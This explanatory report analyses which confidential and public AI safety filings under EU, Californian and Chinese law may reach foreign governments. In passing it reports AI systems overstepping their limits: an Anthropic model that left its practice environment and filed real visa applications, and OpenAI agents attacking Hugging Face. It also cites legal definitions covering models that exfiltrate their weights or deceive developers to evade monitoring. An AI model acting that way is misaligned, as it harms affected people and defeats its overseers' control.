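# Confidential and Public AI Safety Disclosures: What Reaches Foreign Governments

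## What do AI developers disclose, and why would another government care?

Companies that train the most capable AI models publish some safety information, which anyone can read, including foreign governments. They send other information only to a regulator, which is legally required to keep it secret. Authorities that receive these confidential filings include the European Commission's AI Office, California's Office of Emergency Services, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

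People anywhere can misuse a model trained in San Francisco or Hangzhou, and the model can misbehave on computers in countries whose governments have no authority over its developer. Those governments start with the safety information the developer publishes and have reason to want the rest.

### Public and confidential disclosure

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, the lawyer Gauci distinguishes public from confidential disclosure by the safeguards attached. Public disclosure means publishing material, or releasing it to third parties without specific protection, and it exposes a company to reverse engineering and to its competitors. In a confidential disclosure, only particular authorities see the material, and the law requires them to keep it from the public. Gauci argues that neither can replace the other and criticizes the EU's AI Act for failing to distinguish them.

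Confidentiality lets a company tell a regulator things it would never publish, but outsiders can't check the filing or the regulator's assessment of it. Rules meant to keep trade secrets from competitors also prevent friendly governments from seeing these filings unless an agreement allows it.

Even a developer's own government may not see what the developer discloses abroad. The EU's rules cover any company that sells an advanced model in Europe, so American developers must give the EU information that the US government has no automatic right to see. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. The experts who led its drafting expected these disclosures to give the EU's AI Office "unique information".

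### The documents

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, though the legal threshold varies by law. *California SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a model belongs to its top risk class if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The European code was drafted on the assumption that it would cover between 5 and 15 companies.

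The safety framework is a developer's standing document on how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks across its models. It sets out the capability thresholds at which the company will take further precautions. In the European version, the developer also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has yet reached.

Developers publish a transparency report for each model at release, often calling it a "system card" or "model card". California requires only basic facts (release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use), but large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and outside evaluators' role. They may redact information, but must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow.

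Developers that sign the European code also send the AI Office a Model Report, which contains far more. It includes all evaluation results that bear on the model's severe risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also describes the limits of the safeguards and outlines how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months.

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what goes in the model documentation file, including the architecture, the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), the training methods, the origin of the data and the computing power used. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the AI Act's clause on documentation, requires developers to keep this file up to date and give it to the authorities on request. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) only encourages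 them to consider publishing any of it. A rival state would probably want this file more than the others because it comes closest to showing how to build the model.

An incident report describes something that went wrong. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) define incidents to include both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Legal definitions are narrower and vary by jurisdiction. If thieves copy a model's weights (its trained parameters) and nobody gets hurt, the European code calls for a report on a "serious incident", but the theft alone would not meet California's definition of a "critical safety incident".

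| Jurisdiction | What anyone can read | What only the authorities receive |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Summaries of the safety framework and Model Report, where needed to deal with severe risks; a summary of training content | Full safety framework and Model Report; documentation file on request; serious incident reports |
| California | Safety framework and transparency report, with redactions; from 2027, a yearly report on incidents without names | Summaries of risk assessments on models used inside the company; critical safety incident reports |
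| China | A list of registered services | Safety self-assessment, test questions, blocked keywords and data-labeling rules; test accounts; reports of illegal content |

The Chinese row is tentative. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, draws much of this information from interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024 and describes the procedures as poorly formalized and constantly changing. "Safety" also has a wider meaning in China. The *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the technical document behind the self-assessment, lists more than 30 risks. Some, such as bias and leaked personal data, are familiar abroad. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, others concern how a chatbot should answer questions about Chinese history and the political system. A foreign official who obtained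 one of these filings might therefore learn more about censorship than about weapons or loss of control.

### What a foreign government wants to know

A foreign government needs to find out what a developer's AI models can do, whether the safeguards work, what has already gone wrong, and whether the developer's own government would step in if the company behaved dangerously.

Foreign governments tend to want information about a model's capabilities first, because they have to prepare their own defenses. After revelations about Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, the European Commission was asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Anthropic offered access to Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The AI Office's full powers had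 not yet taken effect, so European officials depended on the company's goodwill.

Published documents describe developers' safeguards more than they show that the safeguards work. The European code lets developers leave out of their public summaries anything that would weaken a safeguard. This is reasonable, but it also removes much of what a skeptical reader would need. A foreign government can partly make up for this by testing the product, but it cannot test a model that the developer uses only in-house. California confidentially collects risk summaries on such models.

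Governments can learn from AI failures that did not affect them. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but found the real one online and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic told the US government. Any other country that takes visa applications online has an interest in how the model got out of its practice environment, but no obvious claim to the details. Governments can also learn from near misses. Hoefer argues that a collection of them can show which controls keep almost failing, whereas an accident reveals one failure.

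The fourth matter, whether the home state would intervene, is the hardest to settle from documents. The state's legal powers are easy to look up, but whether officials would use them against a company they regard as a national asset depends on politics. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, and according to Bit Wise, the Chinese regulator can keep a public chatbot offline until it is satisfied. The filings help a little, since a European safety framework must describe whether and how input from governments affects the decision to go ahead with a model. They are unlikely to cover the home government's own lawful use of a model, which may worry a rival most. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, so a developer has no duty to assess the danger from military use of its model, for example, if that use is lawful.

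### How confidential material can travel

The simplest route to a foreign government is a published summary, which a developer or a regulator draws from the confidential original. These summaries vary widely in how much of the original they include. A European summary must give at least a high-level account of the risk assessment and the safeguards. China's public list gives the model's name, the company, the territory and a registration number, according to DataGuidance's *China* (2024). The list is current. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 72 new services and 49 new applications in the update of May 13, 2026.

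In official sharing, one government gives another the original, or part of it. Article 78 of the EU AI Act permits this with regulators outside the EU if a confidentiality arrangement binds the recipient to keep the material secret. California lists the bodies its officials may give incident reports to, and the list includes no foreign governments.

Outsiders can also draw conclusions from a regulator's visible actions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* describes the European Commission's first known use of its new powers. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had asked selected developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name them. She added that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The news outlet Euractiv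 asked five companies about the requests, and none had replied by the time of publication. Readers abroad could therefore learn what the Commission was worried about and that some companies had been talking to it privately, but not which companies.

The remaining routes are leaks and compelled release. An employee may talk, a hacker may break into a regulator's files, or a court may order a company to produce its records. California has exempted these filings from its public records law, but a lawsuit could still compel disclosure. Hoefer notes that a candid incident report, which describes what engineers knew and when, could be as valuable to a plaintiff as to a safety researcher.

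### Statements made under penalty

A developer that volunteers a false safety claim risks its reputation, and one that misleads a regulator can also be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the AI Act's clause on fines for model developers, caps these fines at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and applies to answers that are "incorrect, incomplete or misleading". Including incomplete answers matters because a voluntary statement can be accurate and still leave out the worst result. The Commission can also check the answers it receives, since it has been able to demand documents and obtain access to models for evaluation since August 2, 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

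California's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, by contrast, covers what a developer publishes as well as what it files, so the threat of a penalty gives foreign readers of a Californian transparency report some protection. But the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading ones.

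Fear of a fine can also make people report less. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and concluded that, for this reason, a system for learning from failures often needs the opposite design from one for punishing them. Gauci adds that companies can withhold material by calling it a trade secret, with little need to prove it. The threat of a fine is probably better at stopping companies from lying about incidents the regulator already knows about than at getting them to report unknown ones.

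There is fair reason to trust a filing more than a press release, but this helps only those who can read the filing. A foreign government without access knows that the developer told the regulator something and that lying would have had serious consequences, but not whether the filing contained good or bad news. The published summary may reassure it a little, since the regulator holds the original and could notice a contradiction. That reassurance depends on trusting the regulator to check and to act on what it finds, and a government that suspects the developer's home state of reckless conduct has little reason to trust that state's officials.

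### Allies, neutral states and rivals

An allied government can use every route and has the best chance of official sharing. It may also be able to bypass the filings. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, enforces no regulations and has hired technical staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Institutes like it usually work by agreement with developers and can examine a model directly, whereas a foreign regulator's file would only describe it. Their lack of regulatory powers may make it harder for them to receive information under the EU AI Act, which refers to sharing with "regulatory authorities".

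Practical obstacles hinder a neutral state more than hostility does. The European rule does not limit confidentiality arrangements to allies, but a country needs a regulator to sign one and must be able to guarantee that it will protect the information it receives. Many governments have neither an AI regulator nor the specialists to interpret a Model Report, so they rely on published summaries and what they can learn by using the models.

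A rival government will seldom receive anything officially. It has the public documents, what it can infer from the regulator's behavior, and whatever it gets from spies or careless officials. It has reason to discount the public documents because the developer wrote them knowing the rival would read them. A stolen filing may seem more believable because the company wrote it for an authority that could fine it and never meant the rival to see it. The same theft could also reveal the model's architecture and training methods, so the AI Act requires authorities to secure the data they collect and delete it once they no longer need it.

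## What does the EU AI Office hold, and what may it share abroad?

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and the AI Act treats any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. This definition appears in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission therefore holds a developer's filing and decides whether a foreign government may see it.

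The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as software that identifies people from their faces, and gave the Office more power over products that developers build on their own models. It did not change Articles 53, 55 and 78, which cover model documentation, the most capable models and confidentiality, so the original rules on what frontier developers file and who may read it still apply.

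### What reaches the Office

The Office receives the most technical file only if it asks the developer for it. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial web edition of the European code, reproduces the conditions for such a request, which must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only the items strictly necessary for the Office's task at that time. The developer keeps each version of the file for ten years after the model's release. The Office may therefore hold no documentation file for a given model, in which case a foreign government could not get one from the Office even if the Commission wanted to share it.

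The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities, or companies that build products on the model. Developers should offer those companies the items marked for them without waiting for a request, so the less sensitive entries circulate among business customers.

Developers that have signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI) send the Office their safety frameworks and Model Reports without being asked. They must give the Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the European market. If the Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must provide an interim version that explains why it considers the risks acceptable. Developers update the report at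 least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, and send each update within five business days.

The Office receives these reports unredacted, except for anything national security laws require the developer to remove. A developer's home government can therefore keep information out of a European filing by passing such a law.

The Office also knows less about some of the models that worry other governments most. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, or to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A Model Report on a released product includes only a high-level account of how the developer's next models may differ, but it must describe how the released model helps to develop, oversee or test other models, which gives the Office some view of work inside the company.

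The AI Office can receive incident reports within days. Article 55(1)(c) requires developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's top risk class, to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act limits the term to four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights. After learning that their model was involved, signatories have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms.

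The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the developer's response and any advice to the authorities, but the analysis of causes can come later. Developers update the report every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and file a final version within 60 days of its resolution. In the early days, when a foreign government would most want a warning, the Office may have a description of the incident but no explanation of its cause.

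The Commission has turned these fields into a reporting template. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The firm doubts that this will necessarily hold in practice. It also suggests that the template should clearly show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which would matter to anyone who later received only one of the reports. The code calls for reports throughout a model's life, but the Act excludes development before release, so it is debatable whether accidents in internal testing, such as those involving OpenAI's agents in 2026, must be reported.

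The Commission can also demand things no developer would put in a filing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials evaluating a model require access to its source code, its weights and the computers that host it. They can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, and the regulation does not cap it there. They can also make the developer switch off logging of what they do. Independent experts evaluating a model for the Commission must follow the same secrecy rules. The regulation requires the Commission to check experts' ties to developers but sets no nationality rule. A foreign expert could conceivably examine a model that their own government has never seen, but telling that government about it would break the secrecy rules.

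Copies of the AI Office's information can spread within the EU. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk product because it lacks information about the underlying model, the EU AI Act's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* (2024) requires the AI Office to supply, within 30 days, whatever the Office considers relevant. This will be rare for now, because the main rules on high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

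### Which fields reveal capability

| Filing | Fields that reveal most | What a reader could work out |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation file | Architecture, computing power, training time, energy use, amount of data, evaluation results | The size of the developer's computing cluster and part of the recipe for the model |
| Model Report | Test scores, comparisons with human performance, new architectures and training techniques, plans for the next six months | What the model could do in the wrong hands and where the research is heading |
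| Serious incident report | Inputs and outputs that led to the harm, safeguards that failed | How to make it happen again |

Some entries reveal more when combined. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* asks for both the number of computing operations used in training and the training time. If a developer reports 10^26 operations over 100 days, its chips together averaged about 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second. If each chip averaged 4 × 10^14, a fair assumption for an advanced 2023-generation chip, the developer used about 29,000 of them. A reader could check this estimate against the reported energy use. A foreign government could then judge how much hardware it would need to train a similar model, or whether the developer had more chips than previously thought.

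The Model Report shows dangerous abilities more directly. Developers must compare there the risks the model poses when its safeguards are in place and when testers have drawn out its full abilities. A user abroad sees only the version with safeguards. The report also describes the developer's security measures and the kinds of attacker they are meant to stop, which would help a government planning to steal the weights.

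The most valuable research secrets may be in a part of the Model Report that is largely unrelated to the model's current behavior. There, developers must tell the Office about changes that affect the wider risk landscape. The code's examples include scaling laws (formulas relating a model's performance to its size, data and computing power) that suggest new ways to improve models, architectures that use computing power much more efficiently, and techniques that make it easier to spread training across many sites. A regulator needs to know about such advances because they could put dangerous models within reach of more people, but a rival state that read about them could use them too.

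Other fields reveal little about how to build anything. In them, the developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, how large a safety margin remains, what would change its mind, and whether outside evaluators influenced its decision. These entries would help a foreign government judge whether the developer was being careful.

### What the public can read

Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* calls for a list of the main data collections and a narrative account of other sources. These summaries are more useful to copyright holders than to foreign security officials.

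The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. A model is listed either because it crossed the Act's computing threshold or because the Commission decided for other reasons that it poses systemic risk. The Commission does not have to state on the list how far a model exceeded the threshold.

The code requires developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They need not publish a Model Report summary for a model that meets the code's criteria for being similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. If all their models meet those criteria, they need not publish a framework summary either. They may also remove sensitive commercial information from what they publish. The published summaries therefore tend to cover the models that add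 risk, which are the ones foreign governments care about, but the developer makes the first judgment about what is necessary.

The Digital Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish its decision when it accepts binding commitments from a company or finds that the company broke the rules. The publication must include the parties' names, the main content of the decision and any penalty. This requirement covers the products now under the Office's supervision, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. It does not make the Model Report on the underlying model public.

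### Article 78, paragraph by paragraph

Article 78(1) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and intellectual property, including source code; the effective implementation of the Act, including inspections; public and national security; criminal and administrative proceedings; and classified information. The protection of trade secrets has an exception for cases covered by another EU law, the Trade Secrets Directive, including journalism and some whistleblowing. A developer's consent would not settle whether the Commission may release a filing, because the developer can give up its own trade secrets but cannot waive the protection of public and national security, which is listed separately.

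Paragraph 2 lets authorities collect only data that is strictly necessary, and requires them to secure it and later delete it. Deletion also limits sharing, because a foreign regulator that asks for documents years after an investigation may find that the Commission no longer has them, though the developer still does.

Paragraph 3 covers information that national authorities exchange in confidence with each other or with the Commission. If the information concerns high-risk systems used in policing, border control, immigration or asylum, and disclosing it would endanger security, officials must consult the authority that supplied it and the body using the system before they disclose it. When such a body developed the system itself, the technical documents stay on its premises and only officials with security clearance may read them. These provisions will seldom affect a Model Report, because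 a company sends it directly to the AI Office.

Under paragraph 4, the duties in the first three paragraphs do not affect authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". Nor do they affect duties to provide information under national criminal law. Paragraph 4 creates no new right to share, but it could help the Office in an emergency. If the Office learned of a flaw that put hospitals in several countries at risk, and had a legal basis for issuing a warning, it could argue that the secrecy duties did not prevent it from doing so. The Office could use the warning to tell a foreign government what to defend against without handing over the report behind it.

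Only paragraph 5 covers regulators outside the EU. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, which explains the Act's secrecy rules, gives their purpose as trust and cooperation among authorities "on Union and national level". It offers little guidance on how open the Commission should be with anyone else.

### Does Article 78 protect trade secrets too well?

Gauci argues that the article puts regulators at a disadvantage, partly because companies can too easily call material a trade secret. Authorities may ask only for what is strictly necessary, a standard the Act does not define. If a company claimed secrecy, regulators might have to go to court before they could read the material.

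Gauci contrasts this with *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A credit-scoring company had refused to explain its automated decision to the person it affected, citing trade secrets. The court held that an authority or court, not the company, had to weigh secrecy against the right to an explanation. Gauci wants the AI Act to take the same approach and give companies 30 days to justify a claim of secrecy. If they failed, regulators would automatically see the material in a secure setting.

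Article 78 supports only part of this criticism. Officials can request only what is strictly necessary, but the article gives companies no right to refuse a proper request. Gauci also says the article requires that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement". Those words are not in the article, although it lists the Act's effective implementation among the interests to protect. For frontier models, a company also gains less by simply claiming secrecy, because the code requires unredacted reports and incomplete answers can be fined.

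The Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 comes close to the procedure Gauci wants. Once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can set a deadline for a company to justify each secrecy claim, document by document. By the same deadline, the company can be required to supply a redacted version with a short description of each removal. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. Officials can also override a valid claim if the interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in secrecy, after giving the company at least a week to object.

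That answers much of the complaint for formal proceedings, but a Model Report filed in the ordinary way falls outside them. It also changes little for foreign governments, because it addresses Gauci's concern about whether the regulator can get the file, and their difficulty starts after the regulator has it.

### The test for sharing abroad

Article 78(5) allows but does not require the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with foreign regulatory authorities. The exchange must be necessary and respect international and trade agreements, and a suitable confidentiality arrangement must be in place. The paragraph does not require the Commission or member states to ask or notify the developer.

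The AI Office can easily show that a disclosure is necessary when it needs something in return, but less easily when a foreign government simply wants to know how dangerous a model is. For example, if an attack on a European company ran through servers in Japan, the Office might have to describe its evidence to get a Japanese regulator's help. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that the United States and its close allies should share selected information about AI security incidents. They expect the AI Office to receive material that could help protect the American public.

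That is a good policy reason for sharing, but the Act's stated purpose is to protect people from the harmful effects of AI "in the Union". The Commission would probably have to argue that a danger in the United States could soon reach Europe, which should not be difficult for models that people use in both places.

The condition about international agreements is more likely to affect the terms of a transfer than to prevent it. World Trade Organization rules protect trade secrets, and some EU trade agreements, including the one with Britain, restrict governments' demands for source code but allow exceptions for regulators. An arrangement would probably have to forbid the recipient from passing a developer's filing to a competitor in the recipient's own country.

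The Act defines several kinds of European authority but not a "regulatory authority" of another country. On a narrow reading, the term covers only bodies that can make or enforce binding rules. A broader reading would include any public body with an official role in overseeing AI, even if developers' cooperation with it is voluntary. The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning better. The argument for the broader one is that information is exchanged so that it can be used well, and testing institutes may be better at using it than many regulators.

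The last condition requires an arrangement "guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality" to be concluded before officials send a filing. The Act does not define "adequate", but the Commission would have to consider the recipient country's freedom-of-information law, the powers of its courts and legislature to demand documents, and whether its intelligence services could read the regulator's files. Each member state may also conclude its own arrangement. National authorities hold fewer filings on frontier models than the AI Office does, but they receive some incident reports and could become a second route for information to reach foreign governments.

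### Four possible recipients

Britain's AI Security Institute has the staff to understand a Model Report but no regulatory powers, so it does not qualify under the narrow reading. Britain could name a body with those powers, such as Ofcom, its communications regulator, and let the institute advise on what that body received. The arrangement would have to permit the regulator to share the material with the institute, since doing so would otherwise be a breach of confidence, even within the same government.

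The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's model-testing body, has the same problem. The Federal Trade Commission is clearly a regulator, but its job is consumer protection and competition, and it would have to show why it needed a report on, say, biological weapons risk. California's Office of Emergency Services receives safety filings by law, but it is uncertain whether a state agency is a regulatory authority of a "third country", and the European Commission might not want to bypass the federal government by dealing with California directly.

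Singapore's AI Safety Institute is also a research and testing body, but the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecommunications and media, is an obvious alternative. Singapore could meet this condition without creating a new institution if the Commission accepted a regulator whose enforcement powers lie mostly outside frontier AI.

The Cyberspace Administration of China is the only one of the four countries' main AI bodies that clearly regulates AI services. But its promise of confidentiality would be hard to accept as a guarantee, because it is also an office of the Communist Party and Chinese law obliges organizations to support state intelligence work. The Commission could also refuse to share information with it on grounds of public security.

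The requirement for a "regulatory authority" is therefore a poor measure of whom the EU can trust. The British and American institutes, which have the most relevant expertise, may not qualify, while the Chinese regulator clearly does. The EU has to rely mainly on the confidentiality arrangement to keep filings from a rival.

### Is there an arrangement?

It is unclear whether the Commission or any member state has concluded an arrangement for AI Act filings. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena wrote that Article 78(5) enables sharing where such agreements exist, but gave no example. Article 78 does not require the Commission to announce an arrangement, so a lack of public evidence does not rule one out.

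The nearest public candidate is the arrangement that the Commission's services signed with Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information in November 2024. The European Commission's announcement, *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024), lists information exchange, joint testing, tools and benchmarks, standards and research. It mentions neither developers' confidential filings nor a guarantee of confidentiality. The two sides could do everything on the list with published research, their own test methods and models that both can already use.

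The timing also suggests that the arrangement was not designed for sharing confidential filings. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, more than eight months after the signing. When the partners signed, the Commission had not published the code, so no developer had sent the AI Office a Model Report under it. As publicly described, the arrangement does not cover confidential filings. The partners could add such filings later because they left open "further areas of collaboration", but Article 78(5) would first require a guarantee of confidentiality.

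The EU also has agreements with Britain and the United States on protecting classified information. These do not automatically apply to a Model Report, which is usually confidential because it contains trade secrets and details of safeguards, not because a government has classified it. If the Commission classified a report, one of these agreements might provide the necessary guarantee, but the Commission would still have to find a recipient that counted as a regulatory authority.

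### Asking for the documents

A foreign government could also request documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's public access-to-documents law, which covers documents the Commission has received as well as those it wrote. The law gives a right of access to EU citizens and to people and companies based in the EU. It also allows the institutions to accept requests from elsewhere, and the Commission's 2001 rules of procedure gave foreign citizens and companies the same terms. It is less clear whether a foreign state can apply in its own name, but this hardly matters in practice, because the government could have a Brussels law firm make the request without giving reasons.

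The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer a request for documents, and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. It must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, defense or international relations. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favors disclosure. If it is unclear whether an exception applies to a developer's document, officials must consult the developer. An applicant who is refused can ask the Commission to reconsider and then go to court.

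Investigation files are especially hard to obtain this way. In cases about state aid, mergers and cartels, the Court of Justice has let the Commission presume that releasing documents from such a file would cause harm, without examining each one, partly because the public should not get around the special rules on who may read the file. The AI Act now has similar rules. A developer under investigation can see the file only after the Commission sends it preliminary findings, and only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read documents in full. The Commission would probably claim the same presumption for its AI investigations.

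A Model Report that is not part of an investigation might need closer examination. The Commission could cite Article 78 and the developer's commercial interests to withhold the sensitive parts, but would have a weaker case for withholding a passage the developer had already published in its summary. The applicant might also learn that a report existed and when it arrived.

Anything the Commission releases under this law is in effect public, because the law has no procedure for showing a document to one applicant in confidence. A foreign government that won its case would get the same redacted document that the developer's competitors could get.

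## What do US authorities hold, and may it leave the country?

Unlike the EU's AI Act, California's law, the first of three state laws on incidents at frontier developers, has no clause on sending confidential filings to foreign regulators. Federal agencies depend mostly on what developers agree to tell them. A foreign government that wants an American filing therefore has to get it from the federal government or the developer.

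### California's incident reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
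- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading its developer's or user's control; or, without meaningful human supervision, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

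Most of this definition requires that someone has already been harmed. This requirement was a late change. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists it among the amendments that addressed opponents' concerns. Arnold and Llerena object that governments would learn little they didn't already know from a law limited to mass harm.

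Only the deception category covers warning signs that appear before anyone is hurt, and it is hard to apply. The developer has to decide that the model was deceptive and that the event showed a higher risk of catastrophe, but officials could not judge either point without a report. The state's Office of Emergency Services concluded that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

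The definition does not depend on where the harm occurs. If a Californian company's model contributed to deaths in Brazil, the company might have to report them to California, but SB 53 would not require the state to tell Brazil. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, predicts that many governments will want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders.

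Developers must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The reporting form needs to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to, whereas the European code requires regular updates. The Californian office could design a longer form, but SB 53 gives it no express power to demand the logs or the inputs that triggered the failure. A foreign government might learn less from one of these reports than from a detailed company blog post.

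### Risk summaries on models used in-house

California's most sensitive AI filings are probably the summaries that large developers send to its Office of Emergency Services. They summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of frontier models, which can include models more capable than any on sale. Developers send them every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

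An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that amendments removed them from the public disclosure requirements and substituted confidential summaries. Foreign governments lost more from this change than from any other amendment the committee lists, because they could otherwise have downloaded the assessments.

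The summaries may contain little detail, because SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the underlying assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only the risks it has assessed, it has a reason to assess less, or less rigorously. SB 53 weakens that incentive somewhat, because large developers must publish a framework that covers risks from internal use, and the state can fine them for not following it.

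A federal contract can also keep information out of the filing. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If the Pentagon bought a model on condition that the developer keep certain tests secret, the developer could argue that it had to omit them from its summary.

Developers submit both kinds of filing through a secure portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Outsiders do not know how many they have submitted. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

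### Where the state may send them

Anyone, including people abroad, can ask a California agency for its records under the state's Public Records Act. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from employees from that Act. The Legislature justified the exemption by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

The onward-sharing rules are in section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces.

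| Filing | Who may receive it from the state | What the state must report |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident report | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Anonymized, combined information each year from 2027 |
| Employee's report of a danger or violation | The same recipients | Anonymized, combined information each year from 2027 |
| Summary of risks from internal use | None listed; access limited to personnel with a specific need to know | Nothing |

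Under SB 53, California's Attorney General or Office of Emergency Services decides whether to pass on an incident report. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. They can still send the report after weighing these risks, and the law does not require them to consult the developer first. They may also edit the report. The news organization CalMatters reported that even the copies for legislators and the governor could be redacted where companies claimed trade secrets.

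It is less clear whether the state may share the internal-use summaries. SB 53 does not expressly forbid it, and "personnel" with a need to know could conceivably include federal officials. But the Legislature listed two kinds of document that officials may pass on, left out the summaries, and added a special rule restricting access to them. The better reading is that the summaries stay with the Office of Emergency Services. If so, the federal government has no right to see them, and foreign governments could not get them from it.

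### Could California send a report abroad itself?

US authorities are probably not allowed to send incident reports abroad. If officials had a general power to share them with anyone they trusted, the list of recipients would serve little purpose.

Under the Public Records Act, an agency that discloses an exempt record to a member of the public usually gives up the right to withhold it from others. The agency keeps that right if it discloses the record to a governmental agency that agrees to keep it confidential, and California could argue that a foreign regulator qualifies. But this rule only preserves an exemption after a disclosure. It does not clearly authorize the disclosure, and it does not mention foreign governments.

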